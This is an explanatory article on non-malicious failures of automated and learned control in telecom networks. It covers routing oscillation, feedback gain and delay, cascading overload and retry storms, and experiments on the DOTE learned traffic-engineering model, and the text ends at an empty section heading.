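# AI failures in telecom network control when no attacker is involved

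## How networks are controlled automatically and what counts as an AI failure

Software does much of the work of running a telecom network. Programs route traffic, distribute phones among neighbouring radio cells, and find and repair faults. Engineers wrote the rules for many of these programs by hand, while others were trained on data. Either kind can slow a service or cut it off without an attacker. When an AI system does this, because of its own behaviour or the way an operator deployed it, the event is a non-malicious AI failure.

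### The parts of a network

A video stream on a phone passes through three parts of the operator's network. The radio access network, made up of base stations and their software, connects phones to the core. The core network checks that the subscriber may use the service, tracks the phone's location and opens its connection to the internet or to another phone. The backbone, a mesh of optical fibre and large routers, carries the combined traffic of whole regions between cities and data centres. A bad setting at one base station harms service for the people near it, but one in the core or the backbone can affect every customer in the country.

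In each part, some equipment carries the traffic (the data plane) and separate software decides where it goes (the control plane). A backbone router looks up each packet's destination in a table, which the control software fills in, and sends the packet out on the link listed there. If that software stops, the router can keep forwarding with the table it has. A network built to keep its last working settings when it loses the controller "fails static". Wrong entries are a harder problem than missing software, because a router with no hardware fault will then send traffic towards a congested link, or nowhere at all, without setting off its hardware alarms.

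### One turn of the control loop

Control software repeatedly measures the network, decides what to do and acts. A simple example is traffic engineering, which means choosing how much traffic each path carries so that no link exceeds its capacity. Suppose two routes join two cities. The northern route can carry 100 gigabits per second and the southern route 50, and customers are sending 90 gigabits per second from one city to the other.

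The controller begins by collecting traffic counts from the routers, and finds 80 gigabits per second on the northern route and 10 on the southern. Dividing each load by the route's capacity gives 80% and 20%. The higher figure is the maximum link utilisation, the load on the busiest link divided by that link's capacity, and many traffic-engineering programs try to make it as small as possible. With *x* gigabits per second on the northern route, the quantity to minimise is

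max( *x* / 100, (90 − *x*) / 50 ).

It is smallest at *x* = 60, where the two fractions are equal and both routes run at 60% of capacity. The controller sends the new shares to the routers where traffic enters the network, waits, and collects fresh counts to check whether the loads match the plan.

That calculation is correct, but it can still cause harm. Suppose a fibre fault cut the southern route's capacity from 50 to 25 just after the controller took its measurements. The route could still have carried its old load of 10, but the new load of 30 exceeds its capacity, so the routers drop the excess traffic. A better optimiser would have made the same mistake because the data was out of date.

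Engineers call the loop closed when the software carries out its own decisions. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, a report for the operators' and suppliers' association TM Forum, describe a closed loop as analysing data to find improvements and then making those changes automatically. Before a change is made, an operator can require an engineer to approve it or have software try it on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. The operator can also have a fallback, a simpler, trusted method that takes over if the main controller looks unreliable while running.

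### Rules, trained models and agents

Conventional automation follows rules written by people rather than learned from data. These rules can involve a lot of mathematics. A program that solves the two-route problem exactly is still conventional, because engineers specified both the goal and the method. A learned controller gets its rule for acting on the network from training, on recorded data or in simulation. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out steps with software tools, such as searching an alarm database and then issuing a command to a router.

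Conventional traffic engineering uses optimisers of the kind just described and routing protocols that find the shortest path using link weights set by engineers. A learned controller can take recent traffic measurements and output the traffic shares directly. A more cautious design uses a trained model only to forecast the next few minutes of traffic, and a conventional optimiser then sets the shares. Outages in such a mixed system take some work to diagnose, because a bad forecast and a bad optimiser can overload the same link.

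Load balancing means spreading users or requests over cells, links or servers. Under a typical rule in the radio access network, a base station whose load passes a threshold hands phones at the edge of its cell to a neighbour sooner than usual. A learned controller sets those handover points itself, often after long trial and error in a simulator that gives higher scores to settings that improve users' speeds.

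Fault management covers detecting faults, finding their cause and repairing them, and language-model agents are now being used for this work. Older systems match alarms against rules. For example, if twenty devices behind one router stop responding at the same time, a rule identifies the router as the suspected cause. A trained model can rank likely causes from past cases, and an agent can read the alarms and logs, propose a cause and perhaps carry out the repair. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the work in a similar way, with machine learning for finding patterns, predicting and deciding, and generative AI for answering maintenance staff's questions and for complex configuration. China Mobile has gone further than most operators, and TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* describes the agents and assistants it built with Huawei for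 its network operation centres.

Trained models can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they were trained on and those in which they are used. Hand-written rules do not have this weakness in the same form. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) gives an example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group for radio access networks. A model learns to aim radio beams from data on users who mostly walked along one diagonal of a square area. It appears to work perfectly when its developers test it on data from the same diagonal. In service, it gives poorer connections to users elsewhere in the square, and the operator's standard tests miss the flaw because they have the same bias towards the diagonal.

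In 2020 such systems were mostly narrow. *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic et al., 2020), a study by the research firm Dialogic for the Dutch telecom regulator, found applications that tuned radio signals, managed power or routed traffic. Several equipment suppliers expected AI to control most network functions eventually, but the researchers doubted that this would fully happen within five years. They also named four properties that determine an application's risk: how far it learns and acts on its own, how predictable it is, how much it can change, and how central it is to the network. On the last two, a model that adjusts one base station's power is much less risky than one that directs traffic for the whole country.

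### Autonomy levels and present deployment

Operators describe their progress toward automation on TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5. The scale divides the control loop into activities, and the level depends on whether people or the system perform each one. Awareness is roughly the measuring step, analysis is working out what the measurements mean, and intent is setting the goal.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
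|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual operation | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1: assisted operation | shared | shared | people | people | people |
| 2: partial autonomy | system | shared | shared | people | people |
| 3: conditional autonomy | system | system | shared | shared | people |
| 4: high autonomy | system | system | system | system | shared |
| 5: full autonomy | system | system | system | system | system |

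The lower levels need little or no AI. At Level 1 the system performs a single repetitive task that staff configured in advance. At Level 2 it runs particular pieces of equipment in a closed loop using fixed rules. People still make the decisions, presumably in the sense that they wrote those rules. At Level 3 the system can adjust itself in certain parts of the network, under policies that can change with conditions. TM Forum's definitions first include AI modelling and continuous learning at Level 4, along with prediction and control across several parts of the network. Level 5 extends this to all services and to partners' networks. A Level 3 network may therefore have no learned controller, and a network's level alone is not evidence that AI made a particular decision.

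Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that assessors score one job in one part of the network, so a Level 4 certificate does not describe a whole network. The Australian operator NBN Co, with Ericsson, earned its certificate in June 2026 for keeping up service quality on fixed wireless links when weather bends radio signals. Ericsson says that an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", a qualifier that leaves unusual cases to staff.

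Most operators' networks, taken as a whole, are well below Level 4. A TM Forum report from March 2026, covered in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In the accompanying survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Other estimates are lower. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, written with TM Forum, reports an average level of 1.9 for 2025. It puts 6% of operators at Level 4 and says 22% expect to reach that level within three years. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.

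The estimates differ partly because the organisations counted different things. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* draws on operators' assessments of individual jobs, which averaged 3.7 in 2025, yet Bain places most operators at Level 1 to 2 across everything they run. Operators have tended to assess the easier jobs first. They also largely assign their own scores, and TM Forum itself has found its scoring tool too subjective. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at the software supplier Blue Planet said that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2, while operators publicly claim 3 or 4. Blue Planet sells automation, so it may overstate how much remains to be done. Even so, the typical operator is probably near Level 2, with a few jobs at some operators at or close to Level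 4.

Progress also varies by task. In Bain's figures, saving energy averages 3.9 and fault management 2.7, while changes to network equipment and configuration average only 1.9. *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (Poulos, 2026) reports that TM Forum's leaders told its Bangkok event in November 2026 that the most advanced networks are still progressing, mostly in Asia. The association awarded more than 35 certificates there, according to *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (TeleSemana, 2026). The Malaysian operator DNB and Ericsson obtained one that month for AI-driven fault management in the radio access network (Tanner, *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*). For the industry at large, *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions,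 and says the longer-term ambition is for them to act without human intervention.

### Where an AI failure begins and ends

With AI in some control loops and absent from many others, a definition has to say which events count. The fullest one for this industry comes from Agarwal and Nene, who work at India's telecom ministry and a defence institute and write in a personal capacity. A telecommunications AI incident, in their definition, is any event or malfunction in which the deployment or operation of an AI system in a telecom network or service leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

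- telecom functions stop, get worse or fall under manipulation;
- someone gains unauthorised access to network resources or data, or alters or misuses them;
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable results enter an automated process;
- people, property or the environment suffer harm.

The definition covers both malicious and accidental events. It is deliberately broad so that regulators hear of failures that rules on cyberattacks and data breaches leave out. The paper compares it with the EU's AI Act, under which a disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to count as a serious incident. A model whose performance decays over months, gradually worsening a region's service, would not meet that test.

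Agarwal and Nene then list twelve kinds of incident that are neither attacks nor data breaches. Five concern traffic and capacity: optimisation that degrades quality in certain regions, traffic management that favours low-value traffic, self-learning models that adapt erratically to demand and destabilise part of the network, models that misread seasonal or regional demand and provide too little capacity, and models trained on too little data that scale the network up or down too far. Two concern faults. Predictive maintenance may raise false alarms or miss real hardware faults, and software that ranks repairs during an outage may leave the customers in greatest need waiting. Another two are configuration errors and upgrades or reboots at peak hours. The last three concern customers more directly: service levels that depend on the brand of a person's handset, biased recommendations about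 offers or support, and mistakes in translation or speech recognition on help lines.

The authors call these examples illustrative. They are plausible kinds of event drawn from research and industry analysis, not records of actual outages. The list can show where to look for failures but not how often they happen.

Failures of network control need a narrower definition, with three conditions. First, no attacker is involved. Second, service to users gets worse or stops. This excludes a model that overreacts but only raises the operator's costs, and a bias that never affects anyone's connection. Third, an automated decision helped cause the harm, meaning that software chose or carried out an action without which the harm would have been smaller or absent. A digger cutting a cable does not meet this third condition, but an overload does if recovery software caused it by moving the cable's traffic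 onto a link that could not carry it.

Conventional automation can also meet all three conditions. An event that meets them is an AI failure only if a learned component or a language-model agent supplied the harmful decision or an input to that decision, or if the operator deployed the component or agent in a way that caused the harm. In the mixed traffic-engineering system, the overload would be an AI failure if the forecast missed the evening peak. If the forecast was right but a hand-written script sent the wrong shares to the routers, the overload would be a failure of conventional automation.

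Public accounts often blur the line between trained models and rules. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network. The figure shows how much software now does without waiting for an engineer, but not how many of the adjustments came from trained models and how many from rules. Investigators would need to establish that first after an outage.

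The distinction matters because most well-documented outages involve conventional automation, while most of what researchers know about learned controllers comes from experiments. Counting those outages as AI failures would make AI failures in live networks seem better documented than they are. The outages are still the best evidence of how control loops fail in live networks, and some of the mechanisms, such as stale measurements, do not depend on whether the controller's rule was written by engineers or learned from data. The distinction also affects repairs, because engineers can read a faulty rule and correct it, whereas a faulty model may need new data, retraining or tighter limits on what it can change.

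Agarwal and Nene argue that AI differs in kind from older software in its scale, opacity and autonomy. Scale is the weakest of the three grounds, since an ordinary script can also push a wrong setting to thousands of routers before anyone notices. Opacity is a real difference, because it may be impossible to establish why a large trained model made a particular choice. On autonomy, they argue that a system can drift into behaviour its designers never assessed, which applies most to models that keep learning in service. Distribution shift can still affect a model frozen after training, because the network around it keeps changing.

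## Theory: how reasonable decisions can destabilise a network

A network changes partly because of its own controller. When traffic-engineering software moves traffic from one link to another, it changes the counts it will collect next. Control depends on this feedback, because the new counts show whether the last change worked. But feedback can also make a network swing between congestion and idleness, even when each decision looks sensible given the measurements behind it. The best-known case of this in a working network involved only conventional automation.

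### Delay-based routing on the ARPANET

From 1969, nodes in the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, automatically routed each packet along the path with the lowest estimated delay. A node estimated the delay on a link by counting the packets queuing for it at that instant and adding a fixed constant. Bertsekas (1979), in *Dynamic Behavior of Shortest Path Routing Algorithms for Communication Networks*, explained that this kind of scheme was prone to severe oscillations because the delay estimates determined the routes, which in turn determined the delays.

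Bertsekas's example is a ring of 16 nodes, where all the traffic goes to node 16 and can travel either way round. At first the two directions carry equal loads. Then one node adds a tiny amount of traffic. If the "length" of a link is the traffic on it, within a few updates every node sends its traffic clockwise, then every node sends it anticlockwise, and so on for ever. He proved that any such ring ends up oscillating like this once any of its routes has changed. Adding a constant to each link's length damps the swings, because nodes then prefer routes with few links, but it also makes the routing less sensitive to congestion.

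In May 1979 engineers installed a second algorithm, which McQuillan, Richer and Rosen described in *The New ARPANET Routing Algorithm* (1980). Each node held a complete map of the network and computed its own shortest paths, weighting each link by its delay averaged over ten seconds. This worked well in light traffic, when a packet's delay depends mostly on the length and speed of the line. In heavy traffic most of the delay comes from queuing, and queues change as soon as the routes do.

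*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) illustrates routing oscillation with two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. Most of the traffic is on A at first, so its reported delay is high. Every node recalculates its routes at almost the same moment, and nearly all the traffic moves to B. After the next measurement, B's reported delay is high, and the traffic moves back. At any moment, about half the capacity between the regions is idle while the other half is congested.

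Khanna and Zinky blamed three features of the delay metric. The range of reported delays was so wide that a busy 56 kbit/s line could look 20 times worse than a quiet one. Nothing limited how far a line's reported delay could change from one update to the next, and all the nodes reacted at the same time. Khanna and Zinky also used the network's map and peak-hour traffic from July 1987 to calculate how strongly traffic responded to these reports. If the value reported for an average link equalled the total for four ordinary links, more than 90% of its traffic moved elsewhere. The delay metric would reach that value when the link was about 75% full, so a single report could nearly empty a link that still had spare capacity.

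The metric that replaced it in July 1987 changed only the cost reported for each link, not the route calculation. For a typical land line, the cost stays constant until the line is half full. It then rises to at most three times its minimum, so where all the lines are alike, traffic avoiding a busy line will take a detour of no more than two extra links. The software averages each measurement with earlier ones, and one update can change the cost by only a little more than half a link's worth. At 75% load, the line's cost equals that of two links, and the line loses less than 30% of its traffic.

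Between May and August 1987, average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic grew by 13%. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the shortest available paths were also 18% shorter in August, which explains part of the gain. Khanna and Zinky attributed most of the gain to more stable routing, and a sharp drop in discarded packets supports this explanation. The revised metric could still oscillate, but within limits, so a link no longer lost all its traffic at once.

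Later designers mostly abandoned routing metrics that change with load, according to *Testing Implementation of FAMTAR* (2018), and the widely used protocol EIGRP can count load but has the option turned off by default. *A delay-based routing metric* (2014) describes a design that does use delay. Its designers accept that oscillation is generally unavoidable under congestion and only slow it down, to a period of minutes in the worst case. Traffic engineering, with or without machine learning, makes routes depend on load again, so it has the same problem.

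### Two links and a late measurement

A small invented example shows how strong a reaction is too strong. Two links, A and B, can each carry 10 Gbit/s, and together they carry 12. Let *d* be the load on A minus the load on B. At every step the controller moves a share *g* of the difference from the fuller link to the emptier one. Control engineers call *g* the gain. The move takes *gd* off one link and adds it to the other, so the difference changes by twice that amount:

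*d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*) − 2*g* *d*(*t*) = (1 − 2*g*) *d*(*t*).

The difference shrinks towards zero if the multiplier 1 − 2*g* is between −1 and 1, which is true for any *g* between 0 and 1. A gain of 0.5 balances the links in one step. A gain of 0.7 overshoots, but the difference still shrinks at each step. If it starts at 2, it becomes −0.8, then 0.32, then −0.13.

Now let the measurements arrive one step late. The controller acts on the previous difference, and the equation becomes

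*d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*) − 2*g* *d*(*t* − 1).

Substituting a solution in which *d* is multiplied by the same number *z* at every step gives *z*² − *z* + 2*g* = 0. The difference dies away only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. For a positive *g* up to 0.125, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1. Above that they are complex, so the difference swings back and forth, and both have size √(2*g*), which is below 1 only if *g* is below 0.5. One step of delay therefore halves the range of safe gains, and a second step would lower the limit to about 0.31.

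With *g* = 0.7, the size is √1.4, or about 1.18, so the swings grow by roughly 18% per step. Suppose *d* is 2 at the first two steps, with 7 Gbit/s on link A and 5 Gbit/s on link B.

| Steps after the first two | Difference *d* | Load on A (Gbit/s) | Load on B (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | −3.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
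| 6 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 7 | −6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 | −9.4 | 1.3 | 10.7 |

The trouble starts in the second row, where link B is already fuller but the controller still uses the old difference of 2 and moves another 1.4 Gbit/s from A to B. By the eighth step it assigns 10.7 Gbit/s to B, which drops the excess even though the two links together have 8 Gbit/s to spare. No customer would have noticed the original imbalance if the controller had done nothing.

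Models with more realistic traffic behave similarly. In *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues*, He, Yang and Yu (2025) simulated two service stations with randomly arriving customers and a dispatcher who sends each one to the station with fewer people. Under common assumptions, this is the best possible rule when travel takes no time. When the journey takes 100 minutes and service averages one minute, the two stations fill and empty in turn, and the average wait is nearly three times as long. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) shows that when users all greedily pick the better of two paths, any delay in their information causes oscillation, and older information makes the swings larger and slower. The two-link controller can avoid these swings because a low gain limits how much traffic it moves at a time.

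The two-link model is heavily simplified. Its equation doesn't limit the difference between the links, and two steps after the end of the table it gives a difference of 12.2 Gbit/s, more than the total traffic of 12 Gbit/s. With a real controller, the swings would stop growing once nearly all the traffic was alternating between the links, as on the ARPANET. The model also keeps the total constant, whereas real senders slow down when the network drops their packets. That eases the overload but adds another feedback loop. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) identifies conditions in which two common methods of slowing down oscillate against each other even with no delay.

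The example also omits other factors that would make a real network more or less stable. If many users choose their own paths at different times, or respond to different signals, their moves partly cancel out and the load is likely to oscillate less, as *An Axiomatic Perspective on the Performance Effects of End-Host Path Selection* (2021) points out. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) models measurements that are late, noisy and aggregated, and commands that take time to work. Under these conditions, a controller may detect its mistake only after queues have grown. The figure of 0.5 therefore applies only to the example, but in real networks too, older measurements call for gentler corrections.

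### How an overload spreads

In the two-link example, the controller had time to react but reacted badly. When equipment fails outright, its work must move immediately to other equipment, which may lack the capacity for it. Server overload is the most common cause of cascading failures, according to Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services. In the chapter's example, a group of servers handling 1,000 requests per second must suddenly handle 1,200 because another group has failed.

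A mobile core network might have five identical servers, each able to handle 100 requests per second and receiving 85. If one fails, load-balancing software divides its work equally among the other four. Each now receives 425 / 4, or about 106 requests per second, which is more than it can handle. If the overload crashes one of the four, the remaining three receive about 142 each and will probably soon crash too. If the servers had started at 75 requests per second each, the four survivors would have received about 94 and stayed within capacity.

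In general, take *n* equal servers, each running at a fraction *u* of its capacity. The loss of one raises the load on the others to *un* / (*n* − 1). If overloaded servers crash, the failure spreads when

*u* × *n* / (*n* − 1) > 1, or equivalently *u* > 1 − 1/*n*.

If five servers are each more than 80% full and one fails, dividing its work equally among the other four overloads them. After a second server fails, the same work falls on fewer machines, so the cascade will continue unless some of the load goes away. Equal division is a favourable assumption, because if the software sends all of the failed server's work to one neighbour, that neighbour is overloaded whenever the servers were more than half full.

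A full link drops the excess packets and keeps carrying the rest, so the overload stays on that link until something moves the traffic. Routing software can move it by mistake. Routers send each other short test messages, and if enough of them are lost to congestion, the software may treat the link as failed and move all its traffic to another.

Retries make all of this worse. A phone that loses its registration tries again automatically, apps resend requests that get no answer, and people redial. If repeated attempts add a fraction *r* to the load, the condition for spreading becomes

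*u* × (1 + *r*) × *n* / (*n* − 1) > 1.

Five servers at 75% load can absorb the loss of one if no requests are retried, but the remaining four are overloaded if 7% of requests arrive twice. In the mathematical model in *RetryGuard* (2025), retries rise steeply just as the original load passes the system's capacity, so the number of retries gives little warning beforehand.

Retries can keep an overload going after its cause has disappeared. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer, then retry up to three times. The researchers raised arrivals to 20 per second for 200 seconds, then returned them to normal. Ten minutes later the queue had still not emptied. A queue of 90 requests takes nine seconds to clear, so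 any request that joins behind it times out, and each request can then arrive four times. The server could therefore receive 38 requests per second when it can handle only 10, and it spends much of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

Computer scientists call such a failure metastable. When requests arrive at a steady rate, it can last only if the load including all retries exceeds capacity, as it does here (9.5 × 4 = 38 per second, against a capacity of 10). But exceeding capacity in this way doesn't guarantee that the failure will last. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 per second, the simulated queue emptied quickly, even though the load including all retries was still 32 per second.

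*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to parts that each work properly alone. In the paper's simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, and the client software resends each unanswered request every four steps. The server clears its queue if fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive per step, and the client software clears its list of unanswered requests if answers arrive faster than new requests. After a large enough surge, neither condition holds, because retries fill the queue and the server wastes capacity on requests it has already answered.

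They prove that a metastable failure, as they define it, requires a cycle in which each part's attempt to recover can set another part back. Adding capacity can break the cycle, but so can changing the order in which requests are handled. In their example, a server that handles new requests before retries can recover at the same load. They also analyse an incident at a large gaming platform where the symptom was that the number of active servers oscillated, which suggests that retry storms and routing oscillations are more closely related than they look.

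### What learning adds

Everything described so far can happen without AI. The ARPANET's metric was a short formula, the two-link controller uses one line of arithmetic, and a retry timer is even simpler. The retry studies describe conventional software, mostly in cloud services rather than telecom networks. The same mathematics applies to a learned controller, but its behaviour is harder to check in advance.

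In the two-link example, an engineer can read *g* in the code, compare it with the limit of 0.5 and lower it if necessary. A trained neural network contains no such number. Its effective gain is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, and this can vary with the traffic. For example, a model might usually move 40% of the difference between the links but move 70% when both are nearly full. It could run smoothly for months, then start swinging traffic back and forth between the links on the busiest evening of the year.

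Training can push the gain towards values that destabilise the network. In a simulator where measurements arrive instantly, the best two-link controller has a gain of 0.5, since it balances the load in one step. In a network where measurements are one step late, the same controller makes the load difference between the links cycle through 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0 forever. Testing in the simulator would not reveal this, because the controller scores perfectly there.

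Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that ordinary training does not guarantee how a neural network will behave in a closed loop, which has limited its use in fields such as aerospace. Aviation regulators commonly ask for a gain margin, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The two-link controller with late measurements and *g* = 0.4 has a margin of 1.25. Junnarkar and colleagues built a related, stricter margin into training. If they cannot certify that the controller meets this margin after a training step, their program replaces it with a nearby one that they can certify. They tested this in simulation on a flexible rod mounted on a cart, a system very different from a telecom network.

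Engineers can therefore sometimes determine an unknown gain. One method in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on how sharply the model can respond, then proves that disturbances shrink as they go round the loop. For a restricted class of systems, *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) proves stability under any delay, provided the model's response stays within a known range near the operating point. Such proofs also need a mathematical description of the system under control, and an operator will rarely have an accurate one for a national network whose traffic and equipment keep changing.

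Distribution shift is harmful partly because a learned controller produces an output for any input, however unlike its training data. Suppose training covered differences of up to 3 Gbit/s between the links, and a fibre cut then creates a difference of 9 Gbit/s. The model will still output a number, but nothing in its training determined what that number should be, and the model has no built-in way to flag this. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, warn that a change in conditions can also invalidate a decision that was acceptable when the software made it. Bilal and colleagues list starved traffic, sudden delays and unstable control actions among the possible results of a traffic shift.

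The last difficulty is an objective that leaves out something important, a fault the ARPANET's delay metric also had. Each node took the shortest path available "without regard to how its choice will affect other users", as Khanna and Zinky put it. They argued that under heavy load the goal should be to give the average route a good path, even if some routes get a longer one.

Any program that optimises a score will sacrifice what the score omits whenever doing so raises the score. Consider a base station whose controller maximises the average speed of ten users. Nine of them get 10 Mbit/s and one, at the edge of the cell, gets 2, for an average of 9.2. If the controller cuts off the user at the edge and the others then get 11, the average across all ten rises to 9.9. A conventional optimiser with the same goal would do the same, but a large trained model is opaque, so staff may learn what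 it did only from complaints.

Designers can add the missing terms to the score. A score that counts only energy would reward a controller for switching off cells that people need, because that saves the most power. The learned energy-saving controller in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) also receives feedback on service quality, promised service levels, lost throughput and needless switching between active and low-power modes. The switching term matters because a controller can score well at each moment and still turn cells on and off far too often. Designers must also choose a weight or limit for each added term, and if the weight on service quality is too small, the controller will still switch off cells that people are using.

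## Experiments on learned routing and load balancing

Traffic engineering is convenient for testing how learned controllers cope with unfamiliar conditions, because a simulation needs only a map of the network, the capacity of each link and a record of how much traffic each site sent to every other. Researchers can replay the record, let a trained model choose the paths, and compare the result with the best routing possible in hindsight.

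### How DOTE chooses paths

DOTE, short for Direct Optimization for Traffic Engineering, directly sets the share of traffic each path carries, without the separate traffic forecast that an optimiser usually needs. Perry, Frujeri and colleagues described it in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023), and the conference version, *DOTE*, won a best-paper award. Later researchers have used it as a baseline for comparison.

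Every few minutes, software counts the traffic between each pair of sites and puts the totals in a table called a demand matrix. The entry *D*(*s*, *t*) is the traffic from site *s* to site *t*. Each pair has a fixed set of paths, typically eight in the tests. DOTE reads the twelve latest matrices, which cover an hour if the counts come every five minutes, and outputs a share *x*(*p*) for each path *p*. The shares for one pair add up to 1. The load on a link *e* is then

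*f*(*e*) = Σ *D*(*s*, *t*) × *x*(*p*),

summed over every pair of sites and each of its paths that uses the link. If *c*(*e*) is the link's capacity, the maximum link utilisation is the largest value of *f*(*e*) / *c*(*e*) anywhere in the network.

Training uses this figure directly as the error to reduce. The program takes twelve consecutive matrices from the record and lets a neural network choose the shares. It works out the maximum link utilisation that those shares would have produced on the thirteenth matrix, the traffic that actually followed. Then it adjusts the model's weights, θ, by a small step:

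θ ← θ − α∇*L*.

Here *L* is the maximum link utilisation averaged over a batch of examples, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to the weights, and α is the step size. The slope is easy to compute because calculating utilisation from the shares takes only multiplication, addition and a maximum.

An example from Perry and colleagues, scaled here to round numbers, shows why skipping the forecast can help. Sites A and B both send traffic to D. Each has a direct link to D and a second path through C, and every link can carry 6 Gbit/s. In each interval one site, chosen at random, sends 10 Gbit/s and the other sends 5. The forecast with the smallest average error is 7.5 for both. An optimiser using this forecast sends two-thirds of each site's traffic over the direct link, so the site sending 10 overloads its direct link with 6.7 Gbit/s. If both sites send 60% directly, no link ever exceeds its capacity.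 DOTE learns the 60% split because its training scores how traffic is divided between the paths, whereas the forecaster's training penalises errors equally whether or not they overload a link.

Perry and colleagues tested DOTE on months of recorded traffic from two research networks, the American Abilene (11 nodes) and the European GEANT (23), and from Microsoft's private backbone, which has on the order of 100 nodes. They trained on the first three-quarters of each record and tested on the rest. They compared DOTE with an optimiser given the exact future traffic, information no operator can have.

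DOTE nearly matched it. Its maximum link utilisation was up to 25% better than the other methods' at the median and up to 170% better at the 99th percentile, so the largest gains came in the hardest intervals. On Abilene, where traffic is easy to predict, forecasting traffic and then optimising also worked well. On Microsoft's backbone, DOTE set the shares in 0.2 seconds, while the optimiser took one second.

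An older type of learned router did much worse in the same tests. It had a neural network as large as DOTE's but used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the scores they earn. Perry and colleagues found its routing extremely poor even on Abilene, and suggested that this might be because such models are known to be hard to train. An operator would notice this kind of failure in the first round of testing, so it is easier to catch than a model that passes its tests and then fails on different traffic.

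### When traffic departs from the training data

Perry and colleagues proved that an idealised version of DOTE, with unlimited data and a model able to represent any rule, converges to the best possible traffic shares. The proof assumes that any given stretch of traffic history is as likely in service as in training, which is not true under distribution shift.

In an invented example, two flows, A and B, can each use either of two 10 Gbit/s links. In the training data, A never exceeded 6 Gbit/s and B never exceeded 3. The model is trained to carry as much traffic as possible, an objective that DOTE also supports. Putting both flows on the first link gets a perfect score in training, because their total never exceeds 9 Gbit/s, so training does not push the model toward any other routing. If B later rises to 8 Gbit/s while A is at 6, the first link has 14 Gbit/s to carry and loses at least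 4, while the second is idle. Splitting each flow evenly between the links would have loaded both to 70%.

Training on maximum link utilisation is safer because it rewards spreading the load, but it doesn't remove the problem. When A is at 6 and B at 3, the best result is 4.5 Gbit/s on each link. The model can reach it by splitting both flows evenly, or by sending a quarter of A and all of B over the second link. Both score the same in training. When B rises to 8, the even split loads both links to 70%, but the other puts 9.5 Gbit/s on the second link, which is 95% of its capacity, and a slightly larger surge would overload it.

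The model does see B's higher traffic in its next input and may respond well, but nothing in its training ensures that.

DOTE handled moderate changes well in Perry and colleagues' tests, which multiplied every demand on GEANT by its own random factor. In the hardest version, the factors ranged from 0.65 to 1.35, and maximum link utilisation was 3.8% above the optimum on average and at most 28% above it at the 99th percentile. Independent rises and falls partly cancel out on a shared link, so this noise is milder than the range suggests. Flow B's jump from 3 to 8, by contrast, is a 167% rise that nothing offsets.

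DOTE also ran for four weeks without retraining. For maximum link utilisation, its weekly average gap from the optimum stayed at or below 3.1%. For total traffic carried, the gap on Abilene grew from 1.6% in the first week to 6.2% in the fourth, while on GEANT it stayed near 5%. Since training takes hours, an operator could easily retrain more often than once a month.

A third test removed randomly chosen links from Microsoft's backbone and moved the affected traffic to the surviving paths in proportion to their existing shares. DOTE still did better than forecasting plus optimisation, even when the optimiser was told in advance which links would fail. For this network, forecast errors seem to have mattered more than the failed links.

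These results are encouraging for ordinary drift, noise and random faults, but they don't cover sudden, concentrated surges. Such surges do occur. Perry and colleagues observed that traffic to and from Microsoft's customers can exceed 100 times its average for extended periods. The training data presumably included some surges, so the dangerous ones are those between sites, or in combinations, that the data doesn't contain.

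### Controllers that disagree

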